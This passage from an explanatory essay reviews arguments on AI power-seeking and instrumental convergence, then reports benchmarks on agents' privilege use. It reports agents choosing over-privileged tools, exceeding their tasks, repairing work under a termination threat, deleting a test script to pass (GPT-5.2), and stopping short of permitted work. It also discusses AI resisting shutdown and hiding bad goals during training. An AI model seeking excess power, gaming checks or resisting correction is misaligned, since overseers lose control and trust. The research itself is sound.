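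This limits what anyone can predict about an AI system whose goals they don't know. Some agents would want protection against a few disasters, and others would want a better chance at one rare prize. An observer who predicts only that the system will seek power still doesn't know which of these to expect.

### When near-absolute power is possible

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so this position ranks highest by inclusion, and no other position is better for any goal. Both agents in the table would get a utility of 1 from it. Absolute power includes both kinds of power, so the disagreement about which kind matters disappears.

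An agent might also take large risks to gain power. Suppose the hard-to-please agent can favour one outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 3/5. It then gets a chance to try for absolute power, but will end up with a utility of 0 if it fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 60%. The easy-to-please agent would need a chance above 80% in the same position. If the easy-to-please agent could remove its one bad outcome instead of favouring one outcome, it would already expect a utility of 1 and shouldn't take any risk.

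Nobody can have absolute power in practice, but small changes in the lotteries available to an agent change its expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI system with a good chance of getting such power than about one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals. In a world like that, pursuing power is very risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, as a politician gives up a quiet private life.

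This makes the thesis least informative about the agents companies use now. An assistant working on a calendar task can't get anywhere near absolute power, and a little more access may or may not help it. The thesis is more informative about a future system that could outmatch everyone else, which is also the case that worried Bostrom most.

Even then, more power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which seems likely between people and an AI system with unrelated goals. But neither his theorems nor those of Turner and colleagues establish when an agent that seeks power would also take it from people.

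### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts with an agent whose desires are random, but he finds much less convergence. He proves that his superintelligent agent, Sia, is equally likely to prefer either action in any single choice between two, however different their consequences. For example, if Sia can take over a power station or leave it alone, and no further choices follow, it is equally likely to prefer either.

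Gallow's calculation lets Sia care about anything, including which action she takes. She might want to calculate digits of π and dislike any interruption, even one that would get her more computers. He thinks this is the right way to model real decisions, because real actions always differ in some way that an agent could care about.

Gallow still finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many outcomes gives Sia a mixture of good and bad, so its expected utility is usually near the average. An action with one certain outcome is more often extremely good or extremely bad for her, which gives it a better chance of being the best of several. In an example with three actions, the chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason why seizing resources or inventing technology would leave less to chance, and thinks becoming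 more intelligent might leave more to chance.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her desires, she will get the better of two results, because she will choose the prize she now prefers. If she changes them, she will get a single result, the prize her new desires pick, whether she now likes it or not. If all three results are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, and Gallow accepts that such an agent might resist people who wanted to shut it down and change its goals.

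The last bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is playing a game with five prizes in all, and she can take today's prize or wait for another tomorrow. The first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she waits 80% of the time. The same calculation explains why the robot goes past the off switch.

But a bias towards options that leave more choices for later can make an agent risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if Sia picks the best plan and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play.

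Gallow also doubts that the bias would make Sia likely to get rid of people. A world with other decision-makers may give her more choices than an empty one. An action can also remain very unlikely even if she is biased towards it. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick exactly 500 million. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, since he finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources.

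### Is the thesis true by definition?

Gallow has a separate objection to some defences of the thesis. If power means the ability to pursue one's goals effectively with no downside, the thesis is trivially true. Birthday candles with no downside would be useful for any goal in the same sense, but nobody expects a superintelligence to collect them. If power means having more options, the thesis is no longer trivial, but it may be false. More options can take longer to consider, as with a long menu, and having more options than others can cause resentment.

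Tarsney replies that his definitions don't mention the agent's own goals, so showing that power helps with them requires a proof. He concedes that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but they have consequences that the birthday candles lack. If one position is better than another by interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Turner and colleagues' detour example is further evidence that the claim isn't trivial, because a claim that is true by definition has no counterexamples.

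Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what counts as an outcome. Tarsney says a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed. Gallow treats being destroyed and sitting idle as different outcomes, and thinks an agent with randomly chosen goals is as likely to prefer one as the other. He assumes that no two actions lead to the same outcome. On that assumption, no position can offer all the lotteries of another, so Tarsney's inclusion ranking never applies.

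Tarsney's approach seems better for an agent that cares only about results, such as a system that wants a correct list of free calendar slots and doesn't care how it gets it. Gallow's approach suits an agent that also cares about how it acts, such as one that dislikes deceiving people or taking what nobody gave it. Tarsney accepts that such an agent might turn down power even when power would help, but points out that someone who knows nothing about its values has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to be attracted to it. Developers do know something about the values they are training for, though, and can try to choose goals that give an agent less reason to gain power.

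The two agree about the robot at the junction. Gallow's bias towards later choices also favours the hall, because the hall leads to three possible endings and the off switch leads to only one. They disagree about how often real decisions resemble this one, which a theorem about random goals can't show.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. Gallow's objections to averaging over goals don't affect this argument. But the argument doesn't give the size of the incentive, so *The Veto Variable* concedes that it yields "an incentive, not a prediction". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the power-seeking theorems also fail to establish the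 claim needed for the existential risk case.

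## Does usefulness lead an AI system to pursue power?

The theorems about random goals concern what would help an agent. A real AI system might never pursue power even if power would help it, and many systems have no goals that power could serve. So not all AI systems seek power by default, but some kinds might.

### Which systems the claim could cover

A system can have power as an instrumental goal only if it has goals about the world, can plan how to achieve them, and has some way of getting power that would help. Four kinds of system differ widely on these points.

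| System | Goals about the world | Planning | Power within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | None | None | None |
| Chess engine | None beyond the board | Many moves ahead | None |
| Language model answering a question | Unclear | Can write a plan but not carry it out | Influence on the reader |
| Long-running agent with tools | At least those in its instructions | Makes and carries out plans | Depends on its access and abilities |

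A spam filter gives each message a score and does nothing else. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it can't favor one in which it has more power. A chess engine does compare futures, and it often chooses moves that win pieces, which are a kind of resource. But it plans only chess moves, and no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. Omohundro's chess-playing robot would have a reason to prevent this only if its planning also took into account that it was a machine someone could switch off.

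Language models are harder to classify. A model that answers questions has a lot of information about power and can write a plan for getting it if someone asks. But Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay that a model can be capable of planning without a plan driving what it writes. Tarsney also thinks language models aren't very agentic on their own. They behave more like agents when other software gives them an objective, carries out their plans and reports the results to them.

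A long-running agent works in this way, so the claim applies best to it, though the length of the job still matters. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but the agent may not have time to do it, unlike an agent that has to help a company grow over five years.

Bostrom claimed only that many intelligent agents would pursue such goals, so spam filters aren't counterexamples. The exceptions may also matter less in future, because companies have strong reasons to build agents that can replace human labour. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of the conditions for planning and motivation.

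### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses instrumental convergence as part of a longer argument for existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith wrote it in 2021 as a claim about what would happen by 2070. Each step assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems make plans and understand what power would allow them to do.
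2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
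6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. Each estimate is the product of six probabilities, so small changes to each one can change the total substantially. If every step had a 61% chance, given the steps before it, the total would be about 5%. At 69% for each step, it would be about 11%.

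Convergence supports steps 3 and 4, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that every flaw in an AI's goals leads to power-seeking. Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid that is meant to supply two towns, but in some storms its flawed goals lead it to supply only one. This may do serious harm, but the AI isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that advanced systems that plan in pursuit of flawed goals will generally seek power too, because power would help them achieve those goals and they can see that it would.

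Carlsmith treats the claim that usefulness leads AI systems to pursue power as empirical, so evidence could count against it. Trainers would penalise any power-seeking they saw, and this might teach a system not to consider such plans at all. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand how power could help and still consistently leave it out of its plans.

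He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. Training can therefore teach agents to control resources without rewarding them for it. The experiment can't show how hard this is to prevent, since OpenAI wasn't trying to prevent it.

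### Would agents pursue power, and how far?

Thorstad argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support this argument. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

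Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. The argument for existential risk therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

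A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that an AI may not share the values that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have some undesirable goals, but he argues that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would not threaten humanity. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering humans, or care so much about another goal that the goal outweighed the harm.

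Training sometimes produces the wrong goals. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves. In places with lots of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples come from systems too simple to tell us much about a superintelligence. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he considered far from the best, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

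This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it could carry the plan out, just as the PocketOS agent's written confession was weaker evidence than the command it had sent. An agent can understand a moral rule without being motivated by it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts this distinction but says that anyone who expects AI to lack moral motivation needs to argue for that claim.

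However, the case for existential risk may not need a claim as strong as the last one on Thorstad's list. Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some systems seek power. If 1% of agents would try to seize power when they had the chance, and 100 unrelated agents each had that chance, the probability that at least one tried would be 63%. Copies of the same model are related, so the risk might be concentrated in a few models whose copies nearly all behave alike. An attempt could also fail, but the risk could still be serious even if most agents were harmless.

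Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk matters only if power-seeking is nearly certain. But it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 50%, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

An agent with random goals can also easily have a 50% chance of taking power without any bias towards it, as Gallow's imaginary agent did with the power station. If only one of 1,000 equally likely options involves taking power, the chance is 0.1%. As with the robot's end states, the result depends on how someone divides up the options.

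### Dreamland and shuffled goals

Thorstad has a similar objection to the theorem about shutdown. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

In a variant of this example, the robot at the junction can still go to a hall with three rooms, but the other path now leads to a Dreamland with 97 states. If the robot is patient and its rewards are random, the best state is in Dreamland 97% of the time. The counting argument that predicted the robot would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will go to Dreamland.

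Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept the prediction, developers could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up the counting argument, which treats every state as a separate thing the agent might want.

The second option isn't as bad as Thorstad suggests. An agent's goals may well distinguish between a cured patient and a profitable factory but not between 97 ways of counting sheep. However, this defense relies on a claim about what the agent cares about. The theorem can't establish that claim, so a defender needs evidence about how developers train real systems.

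Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about shuffled goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swap the values, he prefers to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the possible ways to assign the values favour a crime, just as three quarters kept the robot away from the off switch. The added options don't make Thorstad more dangerous, because he was never likely to have the values that favour crime.

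Similarly, a well-trained AI might be very unlikely to end up with a shuffled version of its goals. Thorstad (2024) adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that AI training is as reliable as a good upbringing, and people have much less experience training AI than raising children.

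### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left trained systems for later work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any decision procedure that depends on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, shuffling the settings can make it choose from the second.

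The proof pairs shuffles much as the earlier one did. Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and its settings make it choose to die. Swapping the value of death with the value of either fruit makes it choose that fruit, so every setting that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. With n counterparts for each setting, at least n times as many settings favour survival as death.

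Retargetability doesn't require much intelligence. A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random is retargetable, and it survives two thirds of the time without aiming to survive. A program that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. The theorem's "tendency" therefore refers to how many settings lead to an outcome, whether or not the agent is trying to reach it.

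Turner and Tadepalli still expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so rewards for items in other rooms could not change its behavior. Methods that explore better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if it earns more reward than the key in the first room. By the same reasoning, today's agents might be safe because they can't yet carry out complicated plans to stay in operation, and this protection would disappear as they improved.

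The theorem applies only if shuffling can redirect the decision process and every shuffled setting is possible. To apply it to advanced AI, Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different reward functions would produce agents with different internal goals. Their results aren't worrying if an AI's goals already match human interests, and may not be worrying if shuffling changes only the AI's immediate actions and not the final outcomes it brings about.

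Turner had doubts about treating reward functions as goals. A footnote in the paper cites his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to get reward. Rewards change the network during training, and what it does in a new situation depends on what it learned. So we can't work out how often training will produce a power-seeking agent by counting reward functions.

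Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals an agent might have learned, meaning every goal that would make its behaviour in training optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour fitted both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

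Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Suppose its goal makes shutdown the best choice. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states again and again. If we swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states, the agent does better by staying on. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it:

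share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown ≥ n/(n + 1)

With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that favour one choice or the other favour avoiding shutdown. The agent also has to be patient enough for repeated rewards to count. Reaching a state on the second step and staying there is worth nine immediate visits at a discount rate of 0.9, but only one at a rate of 0.5, and the proof then no longer works for that state.

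Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Its goal is a random choice from all those that fit its training.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- It can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions about the random goal and the new situation. Under them, training puts no limits on the rewards in the new situation, so those rewards can be shuffled freely, and the agent's goals there are as random as in the earlier theorems. But trained networks apply what they learned in one situation to others. A system that learned to stop on request in 10,000 training situations might well stop in the next one, and the proof doesn't account for this.

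This kind of learning can also go wrong, as it did in CoinRun, where the agent applied a consistent but wrong lesson from training. To predict whether an agent will accept shutdown, developers need to know which lessons it tends to learn, which they can't determine by counting all the goals that fit its training.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to fear that training could teach the wrong lessons, without assuming that a system's goals are random. A capable system with bad goals might behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then get high rewards, which would reinforce the bad goals behind its good behaviour. In that case, good behaviour during training would be poor evidence of safety. But the argument starts with a system that already has bad goals and enough foresight to hide them,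 so it doesn't show how often training produces such a system.

### Keeping goals and gathering resources

Some philosophers also question parts of Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise what they call the timing problem, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose a student wants to become a doctor but gives up this goal on Tuesday. On Monday she is still studying for it, and on Wednesday she no longer has it, so she never fails to do what her current goal requires. She may be mistaken about what to want, but that is different from choosing the wrong means.

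This seems right about an agent that loses interest in its goal, but less convincing about one that knows in advance that someone plans to change it. An agent that wants to cure a disease can foresee on Monday that a change on Tuesday will leave the disease uncured, so preventing the change would serve its current goal. Gallow's result about keeping desires concerns a choice like this. The timing problem also doesn't affect the argument for gathering resources, because an agent can need them for a goal it still has.

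In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges that argument by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, the action has to be compared with something. Comparing it with doing nothing won't always work, because doing nothing can be the best way to promote a goal. For example, a job applicant may be certain to get the job unless they send another email.

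His example is a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is almost certainly more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But this is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, extreme resources would help almost any agent more than no resources, but an agent is dangerous only if it prefers extreme resources to moderate ones. For many goals, the extra resources make no difference. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

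Sharadin is right that we can't conclude that every goal would lead an agent to seek extreme resources. But many of the goals people give agents are unlike buying gum. More resources could always help an agent that has to make a company as profitable as possible. Even an agent with a modest goal might seek more resources to make sure it had succeeded, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. But that reason could be very weak, and a small drawback or a mild dislike of taking things from people could outweigh it.

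### When usefulness leads to pursuit

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An agent won't seek power just because one of its goals gives it some reason to. It has to prefer its best plan for gaining power to its best alternative. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out an earlier version of this analysis, also says that the agent must see at least some realistic chance of success. Simplifying Carlsmith's framework, we can say that an agent has more reason to seek power than not if:

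p × S + (1 − p) × F − c > N

Here p is the chance that the plan succeeds, and S and F are how much the agent values the results of success and failure. c is how strongly it dislikes what it would have to do, such as deceiving people, and N is the value of its best alternative.

Suppose an agent values gaining power at 1, trying and failing at 0, and carrying on with its normal work at 0.7. If its dislike of deceiving people lowers the value of seeking power by 0.1, it should try only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the dislike lowers that value by 0.3 or more, even certain success isn't enough. Similarly, Thorstad refuses to rob a bank even if he would almost certainly get away with it, because his aversion to robbery is very strong.

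The calculation changes if an AI could easily take over the world in many different ways. Failure would hardly matter because p would be close to 1. The AI could probably also find a way that avoided most of what it disliked, so c might be close to 0. It would then seek power whenever S was greater than N, and even a slight benefit from having power could be enough. The AI's dislike of particular methods would give people little protection. An AI that objected to ruling over people at all would be safer, because it would put a low value on success itself.

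Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI could plausibly gain this kind of advantage if AI abilities advanced very quickly. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help people improve security and monitor the new one. But people who relied on those systems would be vulnerable if the systems cooperated against them or each stopped following instructions.

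The usefulness of power therefore leads an agent to pursue it when the agent has lasting goals about the world, can plan, and expects more from seeking power than from its best alternative, after allowing for failure and for anything it objects to doing. A broad credential that people have already given the agent can raise p. It can also lower c, because the agent doesn't need to deceive anyone to get access it already has. Excess authority could therefore give an agent a reason to seek more power when it would otherwise have been better off doing its normal work.

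## What AI agents do with access in tests and in use

Because power is useful, an agent may have a reason to seek more access, but only its behaviour shows whether it does. Researchers have observed agents in simulations and investigated several incidents on real systems. In each case, the agent may have wanted the extra access to finish its task, to get a better score from its grader, or to hold power after the task and the grading were over. Access taken for a task can still be an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, but the agent then has no reason to keep it once the task is done. An agent that wanted lasting power would be much harder to deal with.

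### Choosing a broader tool than necessary

Over-privileged tool selection means choosing a tool with more authority when one with less would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, to measure it. The paper's example is similar to the office manager's calendar assistant, but here the agent itself chooses between a calendar tool and one that gives access to the whole workspace.

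The benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and government. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three broad. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a broad one. Two AI models checked whether each tool could complete the task. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a narrow tool could not, or in which the difference in authority between the narrow and broad tools was unclear.

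The agent has up to five turns. The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. After an error, the agent can retry the tool, try another narrow one, switch to a broad one or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

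GPT-5.2 was much more likely to choose a broad tool after narrow tools had failed. It chose a broad tool first in 5 of 544 runs (0.9%). It switched to one in 13 runs after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 runs after trying two. If every run that hadn't yet used a broad tool had continued, the rates for these switches would be 2.4% (13 of 539) and 6.7% (35 of 526). Some runs had probably ended by then, which would make both rates higher.

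Models were most likely to pick tools that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least likely to pick tools that affected more people or systems than the task required. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, chose a broad tool in 42.4% of scenarios about administrator rights and 45.7% of those about safety checks, but in only 13.1% of those about wider effects. Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose actions that remove obstacles, which fits the effect of the errors.

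The agents used all of this access for the task. The benchmark gives them no other use for a broad tool's authority once the job is done, so it can't detect a wish for lasting power. It does show that many models put little weight on how much authority they use, at least when a narrower tool has just failed.

### How much depends on the failures

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Each narrow tool failed on the first call and worked after that, while the broad tools always worked. This setup favours the broad tools. An agent that has seen two narrow tools fail has some reason to doubt the third, but in a real outage the administrator's tool might be down too.

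Parkinson and colleagues also tested three smaller models with narrow tools that never failed. This made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-30B-A3B used a broad tool in 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 87.7% when the narrow tools failed at first. If such failures affected 2% of its ordinary tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B would use a broad tool in about 7.7% of all tasks, and roughly three quarters of those uses would come when nothing had failed. The benchmark's high rates therefore describe agents whose narrow tools have failed, and a deployer shouldn't expect them in normal use.

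The rerun also showed that the original measure misses many uses of broad tools. It doesn't count an agent that tries all three narrow tools once and then uses a broad one, even though a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. By that measure, the model Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a broad tool at some point in 87.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a broad tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is a safe response, and a user could tell it to try again, but an agent that retried would have finished the work with the same narrow access.

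The same model's results can also vary greatly between set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but in 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

### Training and labels

Refusing harmful requests and using little authority for legitimate ones seem to be separate skills. Yang and colleagues tested two small models to see whether safety training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to prefer narrow tools. Ministral-8B's harmfulness score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool selection fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less willing to help with harm, but its rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

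Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small Qwen models to follow least privilege. The models first learned from worked examples in which an agent compares the permissions of its tools and treats a lost connection as temporary. They then practised on simulated tasks, where finishing with a narrow tool earned the highest reward. Using a broad tool was acceptable only after serious attempts with narrow ones, and going straight to a broad tool earned the largest penalty.

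After this training, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% in the main test to 27.0%. The rate fell to 18.9% for a smaller model that reasons at length before acting, and to 39.7% for a similar model without that reasoning. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use fell by at most 3.3 points. The training tasks didn't overlap with the benchmark but followed the same design, so the improvement might not carry over as well to messier work.

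Parkinson and colleagues tried the much easier approach of telling the agent how much authority each tool has. They labeled every tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The agent could ignore the labels. In some runs they also instructed it to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level before moving to a broader tool.

Labels alone reduced early use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But that model's use of broad tools after trying all three narrow ones rose by 15.1 points, so the labels mostly delayed the overreach. Combining the labels with the instruction prevented more overreach.

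| Model | Early use, no help | Early use, labels and instruction | Any use, no help | Any use, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

With both the instruction and the authority label, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. GPT-5.2 and Claude finished more tasks without a broad tool when given only the instruction than when given both. A control label giving each tool's typical response time didn't reduce overreach in any model, so the agents were responding to the information about authority. On two small models, the authority label kept most of its effect even when 30% of its values were random.

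DeepSeek and Kimi still used a broad tool in more than half of the scenarios. Labels and instructions are worth using because they take almost no effort to add, but where a broad tool could do serious damage, the deployer also needs limits the agent can't ignore.

### Looking for power-seeking in system administration

Azarm and colleagues' SysAdmin benchmark tests whether agents gain more resources, independence or ability to persist than their tasks require. Each agent administers a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and works through ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. One task is to create an account that can only read certain logs. An agent that also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine would be seeking power.

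Seven models each did the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 runs in total. In some runs, the agent was told it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, it was told that someone would review its work for shortcuts. An AI judge then read the record of each run and flagged any power-seeking.

| Threat of termination | Warning of review | Tasks flagged, out of 700 |
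|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14 |
| Yes | No | 7 |
| No | Yes | 15 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 |

The threat didn't increase power-seeking, as it probably would have if these models had a strong drive to survive. The lower figure for the threat alone could easily be due to chance.

Two researchers then read all 51 tasks the judge had flagged and agreed that 40 involved power-seeking, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini accounted for about 22 of the 40 cases, and the other six models together had a rate of about 0.75%.

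The researchers also read a random sample of 51 tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, and then some more, and found no power-seeking. They assumed that the judge had missed nothing in the remaining tasks either. By the 3/n rule, however, finding no cases in 51 tasks is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, or around 160 missed cases among the 2,749 unflagged tasks. That would make the overall rate about 7% instead of 1.4%. The extra readings narrow that range, but the corrected figures are still less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

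As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues checked whether their judge could detect power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that it can detect some power-seeking, but an agent following such blunt orders is easy to catch, and one that quietly kept an extra password might not be.

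Many of the flagged cases also seem to reflect confusion more than an attempt to gain power. Gemini could see the names of later tasks in its queue, and after finishing one task it sometimes guessed what the next required and started on it. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of Gemini's score to this kind of error. Gemini exceeded its task in these cases, but it was trying to do more work and gained no obvious advantage for itself.

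Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to self-preservation. When its pass rate fell below the 70% threshold, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly gave the threshold as its reason. It did this much more often when the instructions threatened termination. Because the threat tied its survival to its score, the experiment can't show whether the model was trying to survive or to raise its score.

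Other agents cheated to score well without gaining power. After struggling with one task for 15 turns, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that was supposed to test its work. Azarm and colleagues count such behaviour separately as specification gaming, or passing a test without doing what it was meant to check.

Power-seeking was more common on hard tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those with five or fewer. Similarly, in ToolPrivBench, agents sought more authority when options that required less had failed. But a long task also gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag, so difficulty may not explain all of the increase.

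### Why the two results are compatible

Six of eleven models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios on ToolPrivBench, while no model exceeded about 5% on SysAdmin. The sets of models differ, but GPT-5.2 was tested on both and also scored higher on ToolPrivBench (9.7%) than on SysAdmin (1.5%).

The benchmarks measure different things. Suppose an agent has to correct one employee's record in each of 100 tasks, and in 30 of them it uses the administrator's console, corrects the record and stops. Its rate on ToolPrivBench would be 30%, because a narrower tool would have worked. Its rate on SysAdmin would probably be zero, because it was allowed to use the console and gained nothing it could use later. An agent that always used the narrower tool but also created a hidden account for itself in every task would score zero on ToolPrivBench and 100% on SysAdmin.

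The scoring rules widen the gap. Azarm and colleagues found that their judge flagged too much, so they adjusted it to ignore unneeded administrator commands if using them was standard practice. ToolPrivBench counts cases where an agent chooses more authority than necessary. Its scenarios also give the agent three broad tools and make the narrow ones fail, whereas an agent in SysAdmin has to come up with its own way of gaining power.

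An agent can therefore use too much power while showing little sign of seeking it, so the low SysAdmin rates are no reason to give it broad access. The high ToolPrivBench rates are also poor evidence that agents seek power.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

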